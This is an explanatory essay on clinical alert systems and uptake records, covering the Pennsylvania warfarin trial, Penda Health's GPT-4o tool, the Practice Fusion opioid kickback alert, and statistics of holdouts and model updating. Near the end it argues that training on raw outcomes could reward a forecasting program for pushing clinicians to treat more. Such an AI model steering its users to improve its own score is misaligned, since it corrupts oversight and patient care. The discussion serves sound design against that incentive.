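### A warning that was hard to refuse

Other hospitals have concluded that the alert is right and the doctors should change. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes an experiment at two hospitals affiliated with the University of Pennsylvania, involving warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and a common antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept ordering both.

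Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to either the usual phone call or a *nearly hard-stop* alert, which blocked the order. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. To override the block, clinicians had to phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

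The alert was very effective at changing orders. The researchers counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the other group that would have triggered an alert. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

The researchers also checked each month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four in a group where the alert had affected 52 patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The ten-minute measure would count either of the three-day delays as a success.

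The university's ethics board was at first so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. After seeing the four cases, the board stopped the trial early. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. No one reviewed the charts of patients who received both drugs, so Strom and Schinnar could not determine whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. The trial is still the clearest case here of pressure by obstruction. Clinicians in both groups were supposed to be told about the bleeding risk, so most of the difference in their behavior probably came from how hard it was to proceed.

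### Coaching clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had the same trouble with advice from a language model. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In February 2024, Penda gave them a button that requested feedback on a visit. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

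The second version, AI Consult, automatically sent the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever a clinician finished part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returned a color with its reasons and a suggestion. Green meant no concern, and yellow put a bell on the screen that the clinician could ignore. Red opened a pop-up that she had to acknowledge, but she could then change her decision or keep it.

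*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January 30 and April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to the tool. For the other half, it ran the software in *shadow mode*, which logged the model's responses without showing them to the clinicians. This second half was a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group for whom a system computes advice that nobody sees.

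Penda's managers mainly tracked the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. If a clinician changed a prescription after a red alert, the software checked the new notes and usually returned yellow or green. The visit ended in red if she left the prescription alone.

In the first month, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert outstanding. The rate was only slightly lower when clinicians saw the alerts than in the holdout, where nobody saw them, so the tool was barely changing what clinicians did. Without the holdout, Penda might have been satisfied that more than 60% of visits ended with no red alert outstanding. Clinicians still seemed to like the tool, and about 87% of their ratings of its responses were favorable even in the first two weeks, when complaints were most common.

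A clinician might leave a visit in red because she never saw the alert, didn't read it, or disagreed with it. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the early neglect to clinicians not knowing how important the red alerts were. The software was also partly at fault, because it had become slow and did not always show alerts reliably. Penda fixed the delays and removed some alerts, such as those for missing blood pressure readings in children, which its clinics don't routinely take.

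Penda's managers had also reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound, so from March they tried to get clinicians to act on them. They held teaching sessions about real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. In each clinic they chose a respected colleague to coach the others every week. They also told each clinician her own left-in-red rate and her decile among her peers, and praised those who did well.

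The "left in red" rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. To learn whether care had also improved, the researchers had 108 doctors grade the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors the doctors found in the records of clinicians who had it.

| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the coached period |
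|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the coaching. That is plausible, but Penda randomized access to the tool, not the coaching, and had also repaired the software in the meantime. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for treatment errors overlap, running from −3.0% to 11.1% in the first month and from 6.8% to 18.3% in the coached period.

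### What the "left in red" rate rewarded

The managers had chosen a reasonable measure. The grading doctors found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54.0% of those that ended in yellow and 33.6% of those that ended in green. Errors in diagnosis and history-taking followed the same order. But the final color had no detectable relation to errors in choosing tests, so clinicians' work to clear alerts about tests may have achieved nothing.

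Clinicians could also clear an alert by editing their notes, because the model checked only what they wrote. If it flagged a missing temperature, a clinician could take the temperature or type a plausible number. Korom and colleagues report no sign that anyone invented findings, but notes grew longer. Clinicians with the tool wrote about 500 characters per visit at the start and 600 at the end, while those in the holdout group went from 400 to 490. Since the grading doctors also saw only the notes, fuller notes could have made care look better than it was.

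Language models' grades of the same kinds of records showed larger improvements than the doctors' grades did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's grading and by 12.7% in the doctors'. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people work to improve it. Clinicians had spent weeks writing notes that met one OpenAI model's standards, and another OpenAI model then graded them.

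Still, some of the change was probably real. Visits with the tool took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 in the holdout, and doctors found fewer wrong prescriptions in them. The share of visits that triggered a red alert on the model's first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but not in the holdout. The clinicians with the tool had learned either to treat patients better or to write down what the model checked for, and quite possibly both. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

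Clinicians responded very differently to the coaching. A clinician at the tenth percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. Yielding to every red alert is a perfect record by the managers' measure, but it is ideal only if every red alert is right. Clinicians with the highest rates began leaving more visits in red again toward the end, and Korom and colleagues think they may have lost interest in the tool altogether.

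The holdout also carried a risk for patients. A young adult with chest pain and a racing heart saw a clinician in the shadow group and later died. The software had logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died after red alerts that the clinician may never have seen. Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the advice.

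Penda used GPT-4o as OpenAI had trained it, with no further training on what clinicians did. The model received written instructions and the notes for the current visit. Managers used the record of whether clinicians followed its advice to rewrite the instructions and coach staff, so keeping that record out of training would have changed nothing.

The managers used pressure in some parts of the campaign but not others. A session on a case where an alert caught a mistake gives clinicians a better reason to read the next alert. Telling a clinician that she ranks in the bottom tenth of her peers puts social pressure on her to accept alerts, whether or not she was right to refuse them. Penda describes the rankings as positive encouragement, which they no doubt were for clinicians near the top.

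### The same tool without the coaching

Four days after that study ended, outside researchers and three of its Penda authors began a randomized trial of AI Consult at Penda's 16 clinics, this time without added incentives or enforcement to promote uptake. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool.

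Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them. They rated 49.4% of the alerts definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged that 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

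Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so most of the 716 decisions that reviewers found unjustified cannot have been outright refusals. In at least 484 of them, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. Even if every refusal and every case of full compliance was unjustified, 289 of the unjustified decisions would still be cases of partial compliance. The most common problem was therefore that clinicians followed only part of a recommendation.

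The reviewers may have been too hard on the clinicians, since they worked from records and couldn't examine the patients as the clinicians could. Advice can also be safe and appropriate but not very useful. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri estimates that AI Consult's recommendations help her about half the time, though they are seldom wrong. A yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that she believes she would otherwise have missed.

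The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included lasting symptoms, emergency care and serious mistakes such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favors the tool. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, presumably because the share of patients treated by each group varied greatly between clinics. The interval includes both a substantial benefit and a slight harm.

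The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. A coauthor, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Some clinicians in the control group had presumably used AI Consult in the earlier study, and what they learned from it would make the two groups more alike. As in 2025, the records looked better with the tool. The odds that reviewers gave a treatment plan a higher rating for appropriateness were about 1.7 times as high with it.

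The two studies can't show whether coaching determines if the tool works, because they measured different things. The study with coaching found fewer errors in the notes and no clear effect on patients, and the trial without coaching found much the same. To find out whether coaching clinicians helps patients, Penda would have to give all of them the tool and coach a randomly chosen half.

### An alert that a drug maker paid for

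Penda's managers wanted clinicians to heed the alerts because they believed patients would benefit. The American company Practice Fusion had a financial reason. It gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned money from drug companies. About 30,000 practices used the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* announced in January 2020 that Practice Fusion had admitted taking a kickback of nearly $1 million from an opioid maker. In return, Practice Fusion had built an alert meant to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, which are highly addictive and carry a greater risk of fatal overdose than ordinary ones.

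The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes how the deal came about. In 2013 the two companies discussed using patients' records to screen for people at risk of abusing opioids. They dropped that idea and developed an alert to raise sales. The drug company worried that doctors had become cautious and were prescribing lower doses. It wanted to reach patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release versions, which were less dangerous but less profitable.

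The alert suggested that doctors assess and treat a patient's pain and listed possible treatments, including opioids, without indicating which were medically appropriate. It named no brand and looked like any other clinical prompt, so doctors had no reason to suspect it was an advertisement.

Practice Fusion's staff considered uptake of the alert from the start. One employee calculated that it would bring the drug company 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue, or 5.8 to 7.8 times what the company paid. Staff planned to track how many patients switched from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, and one wrote after a sales meeting, "I made it clear that we would measure success". The drug company's marketing staff helped edit the alert and asked for a box where doctors could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt them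 to reconsider the treatment at a later visit.

The Department of Justice later identified the drug company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which paid Practice Fusion from April to December 2016. Purdue pleaded guilty to conspiring with Practice Fusion. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other alerts that drug companies had allegedly sponsored to increase sales, though Practice Fusion did not admit those claims. The department reports that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts, but it does not estimate how many they would have written anyway.

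An alert of this kind can work without data on whether doctors follow it. This one followed a fixed rule, and no training process rewarded it. People at two companies chose which patients it covered, what it said and when it appeared with sales in mind, and they made most of those choices before any doctor had responded. Limits on drug sellers' access to prescribing data would have made the results harder to measure, but they might not have stopped the deal, because Purdue agreed to pay based on a forecast.

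The agreement that ended the criminal case addressed the content of the alerts instead. It required Practice Fusion to hire an independent organization to review and approve every sponsored alert before doctors could see it. The Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* describes a later dispute in which prosecutors alleged that the company had denied its overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, and had not replaced it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement and settled in March 2022 for a $200,000 fine and eleven more weeks of supervision.

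## What is lost when nobody records whether an alert was acted on

Because Penda recorded what clinicians did after each red alert, it found out that they were ignoring the alerts. If it had recorded only how patients fared, its managers could not have told a false alarm from a warning that a clinician acted on in time, because in both cases the software predicts trouble and the patient turns out fine.

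Suppose a hospital's program flags 100 patients and gives each a 40% chance of deteriorating. The forecast is right, because 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians treat 80 of the 100, chosen regardless of risk, and treatment prevents three quarters of deteriorations. Of those 80 patients, 32 would have deteriorated, and 8 still do. Another 8 of the 20 untreated patients deteriorate, so the total is 16.

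An analyst who has only the forecasts and the outcomes sees that the program forecast a 40% risk but only 16% of patients deteriorated. She concludes that the program overestimates the risk and lowers its forecast. If the program shows an alert only when the forecast is above 30%, similar patients will no longer get one. Clinicians may then leave them untreated, and up to 40% will deteriorate. An analyst who also knows which patients were treated can see that eight of the 20 untreated patients deteriorated. That is 40%, as forecast, so she leaves the forecast unchanged.

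The analyst had reason to lower the forecast. The outcomes would have been the same if clinicians had ignored every alert and only 16 of the flagged patients were going to deteriorate without treatment. In that case, lowering the forecast would have been correct.

With only 20 untreated patients, the 95% confidence interval around 8 in 20 runs from about 19% to 64%, so the hospital would need many more cases. It has these 20 only because clinicians didn't act on every alert. If managers had pressed them to treat all 100 patients, only 10 would have deteriorated, but the hospital would have had no untreated patients to check the forecast against.

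### When clinicians treat the sickest first

Clinicians consider risk when they choose whom to treat. Suppose 50 of the flagged patients are sicker and have a 60% chance of deteriorating without treatment, while the other 50 have a 20% chance. Without treatment, 40 would still deteriorate, and treatment still prevents three quarters of cases. The table shows the average results of different ways of choosing 80 patients to treat.

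| Whom clinicians treat | Deteriorations among all 100 | Deteriorations among the 20 untreated |
|---|---|---|
| 80 patients regardless of risk | 16 | 8 (40%) |
| 45 of the sicker and 35 of the less sick | 14.5 | 6 (30%) |
| All 50 of the sicker and 30 of the less sick | 13 | 4 (20%) |

As clinicians get better at choosing whom to treat, fewer patients deteriorate and the 40% forecast looks less accurate, even to an analyst who checks only untreated patients. The analyst would also underestimate the treatment's effect. In the bottom row, 9 of the 80 treated patients (11%) deteriorate, compared with 20% of untreated patients, so treatment seems to prevent less than half of deteriorations. This problem is called *confounding by intervention*. Treatment changes the outcomes used to judge the forecast, and treated patients differ from untreated ones.

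If the records show who was sicker, she can correct the middle row. Clinicians left 5 sicker patients untreated, and 3 of them (60%) deteriorated. They also left 15 less sick patients untreated, and 3 of those (20%) deteriorated. Applying these rates to all 50 patients in each group, which counts each untreated sicker patient as ten, gives 30 + 10 = 40 deteriorations, as forecast.

This doesn't work for the bottom row, where every sicker patient was treated. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often create this situation by rule, such as by giving extra follow-up to every patient whose readmission score is above 10. The analyst can still see that treatment prevented three quarters of deteriorations among the less sick. If she assumes it works equally well for the sicker, she can work back from the 7.5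 who deteriorated to the 30 who would have without treatment, but she can't use the records to check that assumption.

Both corrections also require a record of how sick each patient was. A nurse who acts because a patient looks gray may not record why. The hospital then has to randomize either who gets the treatment or whose clinicians see the alert in order to separate the effect of the treatment from the reasons for giving it.

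### Updating a model on patients it has helped

Lowering the forecast to 16% is an example of what Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call *naive updating*. The hospital trains a new model on patients whose care the old model influenced, then puts the new one in its place. If *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the patient's details and ρ₀ is the old model's forecast, the two models estimate different things:

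$$\rho_0 \approx \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X\,] \qquad\qquad \rho_1 \approx \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X, \mathrm{do}(\rho_0)\,]$$

The new model, ρ₁, estimates the risk for patients whose clinicians have seen the old forecast. But clinicians stop seeing the old forecast on the day the new model replaces it.

Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. A high estimate of the risk leads to widespread vaccination, after which flu looks like a minor risk and vaccination looks unnecessary. The same can happen with a single risk factor in a model. Suppose a model shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. A new model trained on those patients' original prescriptions and later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger, because most of the people listed as taking it had stopped.

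Better methods don't solve this. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which each new model comes from a more accurate procedure than the last but performs worse in use, so a hospital that compared the results might reject the better model. With repeated updating, the forecast can also alternate forever between two values, or settle at one that remains accurate after doctors act on it, called the performatively stable point. A stable forecast isn't necessarily good for patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the forecast, the forecast could settle at 30%. She would then get milder treatment than her untreated risk calls for, and her actual risk would stay at 30%.

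Deployed models drift in ways that outcomes alone can't explain. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on records of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Surgery and aftercare had improved, which may account for much of the gap. Some of it could come from surgeons taking more care with patients whom the score marked as risky. The death rate would fall in either case, so it can't show how much each contributed.

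Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, report a similar puzzle at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the last year of their data, readmissions may have begun to fall relative to a model's predictions. That could mean the hospital was preventing more readmissions or that the model was becoming less accurate. Davis and colleagues warn that updating a model on such data can remove useful signals from it.

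Information about use did explain another Vanderbilt puzzle. Staff using a suicide-risk model at first had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 the number jumped to about 136 because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader population. Among the kinds of patients it was originally used for, the number was about 22.

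Liley and colleagues suggest recording and modeling the treatments, hiding some patients' forecasts, or dictating in advance what staff must do at each level of risk. If staff always obeyed such a rule, nobody would need to record uptake, because the forecast would determine what they did. But clinicians would no longer be free to refuse, so the program would no longer be an advisor.

### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

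In the example of the 100 flagged patients, a useful program looks inaccurate. A harmful program that looks accurate is more dangerous, because nobody investigates a program that seems to be working. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented but medically plausible example. A cancer center gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

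Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast ones. When everyone got radiotherapy, 70 of the patients with slow tumors and 50 of those with fast tumors survived six months. Without it, 70 and 30 would survive. Under the new policy, 20 more patients therefore die within six months.

The *AUC* is a common measure of a model's performance. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. In this example the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the gap in survival between the two groups has doubled. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

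Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out exactly when this happens in a simple setting, where patients fall into two groups and the old policy treated either everyone or no one. Let *p*(*Y*₁ = 1 | *x*) be the chance of a good outcome for group *x* with treatment, and *p*(*Y*₀ = 1 | *x*) the chance without it. The policies π₀ (old) and π<sub>*f*</sub> (new) are 1 for a group that gets treatment and 0 for one that doesn't. The new policy harms group *x* if and only if

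$$\pi_0(x)=1,\ \ \pi_f(x)=0,\ \ p(Y_1{=}1 \mid x) > p(Y_0{=}1 \mid x)$$

or the policies and the inequality are all reversed. In words, the policy withdraws a treatment that was helping or adds one that hurts. They call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This is certain to happen if doctors treat only patients with a good forecast and the treatment harms neither group. In their simulations, harmful models of this kind appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

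The same rise in AUC would be good news if the center had previously treated nobody, because it would come from patients with good prospects doing even better. An analyst can't tell whether a rising AUC means the model is helping or killing people without knowing who got treatment before and after the model was introduced.

Checking calibration would at least reveal a problem at the cancer center, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast tumors and only 30% now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model leads doctors to treat the two groups differently and is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference. A model that remains perfectly calibrated is therefore useless for deciding whom to treat. The forecast of 40% became miscalibrated because clinicians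 used it well.

Retraining can make a harmful forecast harder to detect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get ECMO, and they die. A model retrained on the next five years of records then predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but the hospital can't find out because it doesn't give them ECMO.

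Doctors followed the rule every time, so even a perfect record of uptake would show only that these patients died without ECMO, not whether ECMO would have saved them. If a few doctors had defied the rule, their patients' outcomes would have supplied the missing evidence, though those doctors would probably have chosen the patients who looked strongest.

The review also describes the reverse case, in which a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Nurses give fluids and steroids in time, so blood pressure doesn't fall and the model seems to overestimate the risk. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow such a model. If they follow it closely and its risk estimates look too high, the hospital may have a reason to use it more widely. Both cases are illustrations, and the review doesn't estimate how often either happens in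 intensive care units.

### Correcting for treatment after the fact

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Even when hospitals do monitor a tool, the usual measures can badly mislead them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated clinicians acting on alerts from a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. As the clinicians acted more often and more effectively, the model's apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, although its forecasts hadn't changed. The AUC fell because clinicians rescued patients the model had flagged, so most of those who still deteriorated were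 ones it had missed.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that separates the alerts' effect on what clinicians do from the treatment's effect on patients. It starts by estimating how much the model changed the overall rate of bad outcomes:

$$CE(M) = CE(I \mid I_{\text{post}})\,P(I_{\text{post}}) - CE(I \mid I_{\text{pre}})\,P(I_{\text{pre}})$$

*CE*(*M*) is the causal effect of the model. *P*(*I*<sub>post</sub>) and *P*(*I*<sub>pre</sub>) are the shares of patients who got the treatment after and before the model arrived, and the *CE*(*I*) terms are the average effect of treatment on those patients. The share of flagged patients who would have deteriorated without the model is then

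$$P(D^{M=0} \mid A) = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

where *D* is deterioration, *A* is an alert, and *M* = 0 means that the model isn't in use.

Suppose the 100 flagged patients were among 1,000 in the hospital, and nobody gave the treatment before the hospital adopted the model. Clinicians now treat 80 of the flagged patients, or 8% of all patients, and prevent 24 deteriorations, so treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by an average of 30 percentage points. The model therefore changes the deterioration rate across all patients by −0.30 × 0.08 = −0.024. The observed deterioration rate among flagged patients is 16%. Flagged patients make up 0.10 of all patients, so their corrected rate is 0.16 + 0.024/0.10 = 40%.

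If clinicians had already been treating 20 such patients regardless of risk, the corrected rate would be 34%. That figure correctly describes what would have happened under the hospital's earlier practice, but not what would have happened without any treatment.

The researchers tested the correction on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, in four scenarios that ranged from a brand-new treatment to a model introduced alongside a competing test. When the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected estimate of the share of alerts that were right was off by about 65% of the true value. The corrected estimates were close to the true values in every scenario.

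This shows that the algebra works, but the simulation was a fairly easy test. Its clinicians never acted on anything missing from the records, whereas real clinicians often do. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden reasons would bias the result, and that nobody can test for them with the records alone. In the 100-patient example, if the hospital misjudged the effect of treatment by 10 percentage points, its corrected rate would be off by 8. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and models that make one prediction per patient, and it assumes that clinicians respond only to the alerts.

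Every version of the correction needs treatment rates from before and after deployment. If a blinding policy hid those rates from everyone, the hospital would have only the uncorrected figure of 16%.

### Hiding some forecasts from clinicians

A holdout, like the one Penda ran in shadow mode, avoids the problem of hidden reasons. The hospital can train the next model on the group whose forecasts it hid, much as a counterfactual oracle trains on erased answers. Because chance decides who is in the group, its patients are on average as sick as everyone else, even in ways nobody wrote down, which adjustment can't guarantee. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that untreated patients whose forecasts were shown are not a substitute, even if the hospital records every treatment, because it is hard to tell how much the forecast influenced each decision.

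A holdout measures what happens under usual care without the forecast. If clinicians would have treated 20 of the 100 flagged patients anyway, regardless of risk, then 34 of every 100 held-out patients would deteriorate, compared with 16 of every 100 whose clinicians saw the alert, so the alert would have prevented 18 deteriorations per 100 patients.

The hospital can make that comparison without knowing what any clinician did, which is the best reply to the case against blinding. It would know whether the alert helped, but not why it did or didn't. If both groups fared equally badly, the forecasts might be wrong, the treatment might not work, or clinicians might have ignored the alerts. Only the last problem calls for the kind of coaching Penda tried.

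Ignored alerts also make a holdout much less sensitive. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study how many cases it takes to detect that predictions change outcomes, when chance decides which of two predictions each case gets. Their formula for the minimum number in each group simplifies to

$$N = \frac{2\chi^2\, m(1 - m)}{(\alpha_0 - \alpha_1)^2}$$

where α₀ and α₁ are the rates of the outcome in the two groups, *m* is the average of those two rates, and χ² is 3.84 for the usual 5% significance level. The same arithmetic applies to alerts that clinicians see or don't see. If nobody gets treatment without an alert, the rates are 40% and 16% when clinicians act on 80 alerts in a hundred, and the formula gives 27 patients per group. If they act on only 16 in a hundred, the rates are 40% and about 35%, and it gives about 780. A test of the minimum size would succeed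 only about half the time, so a hospital that wanted a four-in-five chance would need roughly twice as many.

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with a given number of cases. Even with 10,000 patients per group, a hospital would usually miss a change in a rate from 40% to 39%. If it recorded whether alerts were acted on, it would find out much sooner that clinicians were acting on only 16 in every 100.

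### The price of not warning someone

Holding out patients by hiding their alerts from clinicians harms them if the alerts work. To estimate the 40% rate to within five percentage points, a hospital would need to hold out about 370 flagged patients. If nobody would have treated these patients without an alert, about 89 who would have stayed well would deteriorate because their alerts were hidden. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a tool and it becomes part of standard care, hiding its forecasts puts patients at risk and may unfairly give them fewer resources.

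Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to have a holdout. A holdout confines the cost to the people in it, while a model that nobody can update properly gives everyone worse forecasts. They weigh these costs with the formula

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N - n)$$

where *N* is the number of patients and *n* is the number held out. Each held-out patient has an average cost of *k*₁, such as the chance of falling ill, and each other patient has an average cost of *k*₂(*n*), which falls as the holdout grows because the next model learns from more data. If that cost falls toward a floor *c* as *c* + *a*/*n*, the total is lowest when *n* is about √(*aN*/(*k*₁ − *c*)). The best holdout therefore grows with the square root of the population. A health system with four times as many patients needs to hold out only twice as many, which is half the share.

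Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout is about 10,300 women, or 2.6%, who would get ordinary care without a risk score. A second method gave a holdout of about 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases, roughly 8,170. The exact size therefore matters little, and they advise erring on the large side because a holdout that is too small can produce a poor model for everyone else. Their figures are rough because they lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the model would improve.

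This argument counts total illness and treats one woman's case as exchangeable for another's. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a hospital cannot use a holdout if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a forecast, and must then put up with a worse model. A holdout is easier to justify when ordinary care is already good and the illness is mild, or when nobody knows whether the alert helps. People can be wrong about whether an alert helps, as the ethics board of the warfarin trial in Pennsylvania found.

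Chen and colleagues show how a hospital can evaluate a model more reliably without holding out more patients. Evaluations with trial data usually ignore everyone who got the treatment, and simply adding those patients back biases the results and can favor the wrong model. Their method uses the held-out group to estimate each treated patient's risk without treatment and how much treatment changed it, then reweights the treated patients to resemble an untreated group. In tests on synthetic and real medical data, this picked the better of competing models more reliably than using the untreated group alone. The method works only if the analyst knows who got the treatment.

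Clinicians can also spoil a holdout by learning from the alerts they do see. A doctor who has seen hundreds of pre-eclampsia scores may start to recognize high-risk women without seeing a score. One solution is to randomize doctors or whole hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. But Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

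### Who needs the record

Whoever evaluates or updates an advisor needs a more detailed record of what clinicians did than an "accept" button provides. To correct the 40% forecast, the analyst needed to know which patients got treatment and how sick they were beforehand. Ansari's method also requires the treatment rate from before the program was introduced. A high rate of agreement isn't in itself a sign of success. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that it may reflect either appropriate reliance on the model or too much.

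The program doesn't need these records while it is giving advice. Adding data on clinicians' treatments to its inputs can even make its forecasts worse. Ansari and colleagues explain that sicker patients tend to get more treatment, so an ordinary model learns to associate treatment with higher risk and raises its forecast for people whose risk has just fallen.

A scorer can record whether clinicians acted on an alert without rewarding the program for it, and can use that record to remove an incentive to influence clinicians that blinding would leave in place. Suppose training scores the 40% forecast against raw outcomes. Its expected squared error is 0.24 if clinicians ignore the alerts and 0.192 if they treat 80 of the 100 patients, so the program scores better by getting clinicians to treat more patients. If the scorer uses only the untreated patients, and clinicians chose whom to treat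 regardless of risk, the expected error is 0.24 however many they treat. If clinicians favor the sickest, the scorer has to reweight the untreated patients or use a holdout, and any error in the correction could again reward the program for changing what clinicians do.

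## Designs and rules that restrict who sees uptake

Developers can compromise between showing the record of uptake to everyone and hiding it from everyone. They can let a scorer use uptake to correct a forecast but never reward the program for it. They can also limit who gets the record, when they get it and how detailed it is, or keep some of its effects out of the reward.

### An evaluator who keeps the record

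One arrangement gives the full record to a separate evaluator, who tells the developer only how good the advice was. Stanford's hospitals already have software that could support this. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that stores each prediction in its own database, later pairs it with the patient's outcome, and shows the model's performance on a dashboard. The paper adds that tracking whether clinicians accepted an alert can help estimate the alert's effect on patients. But the team built the system to monitor models, not to keep information from the people who train them.

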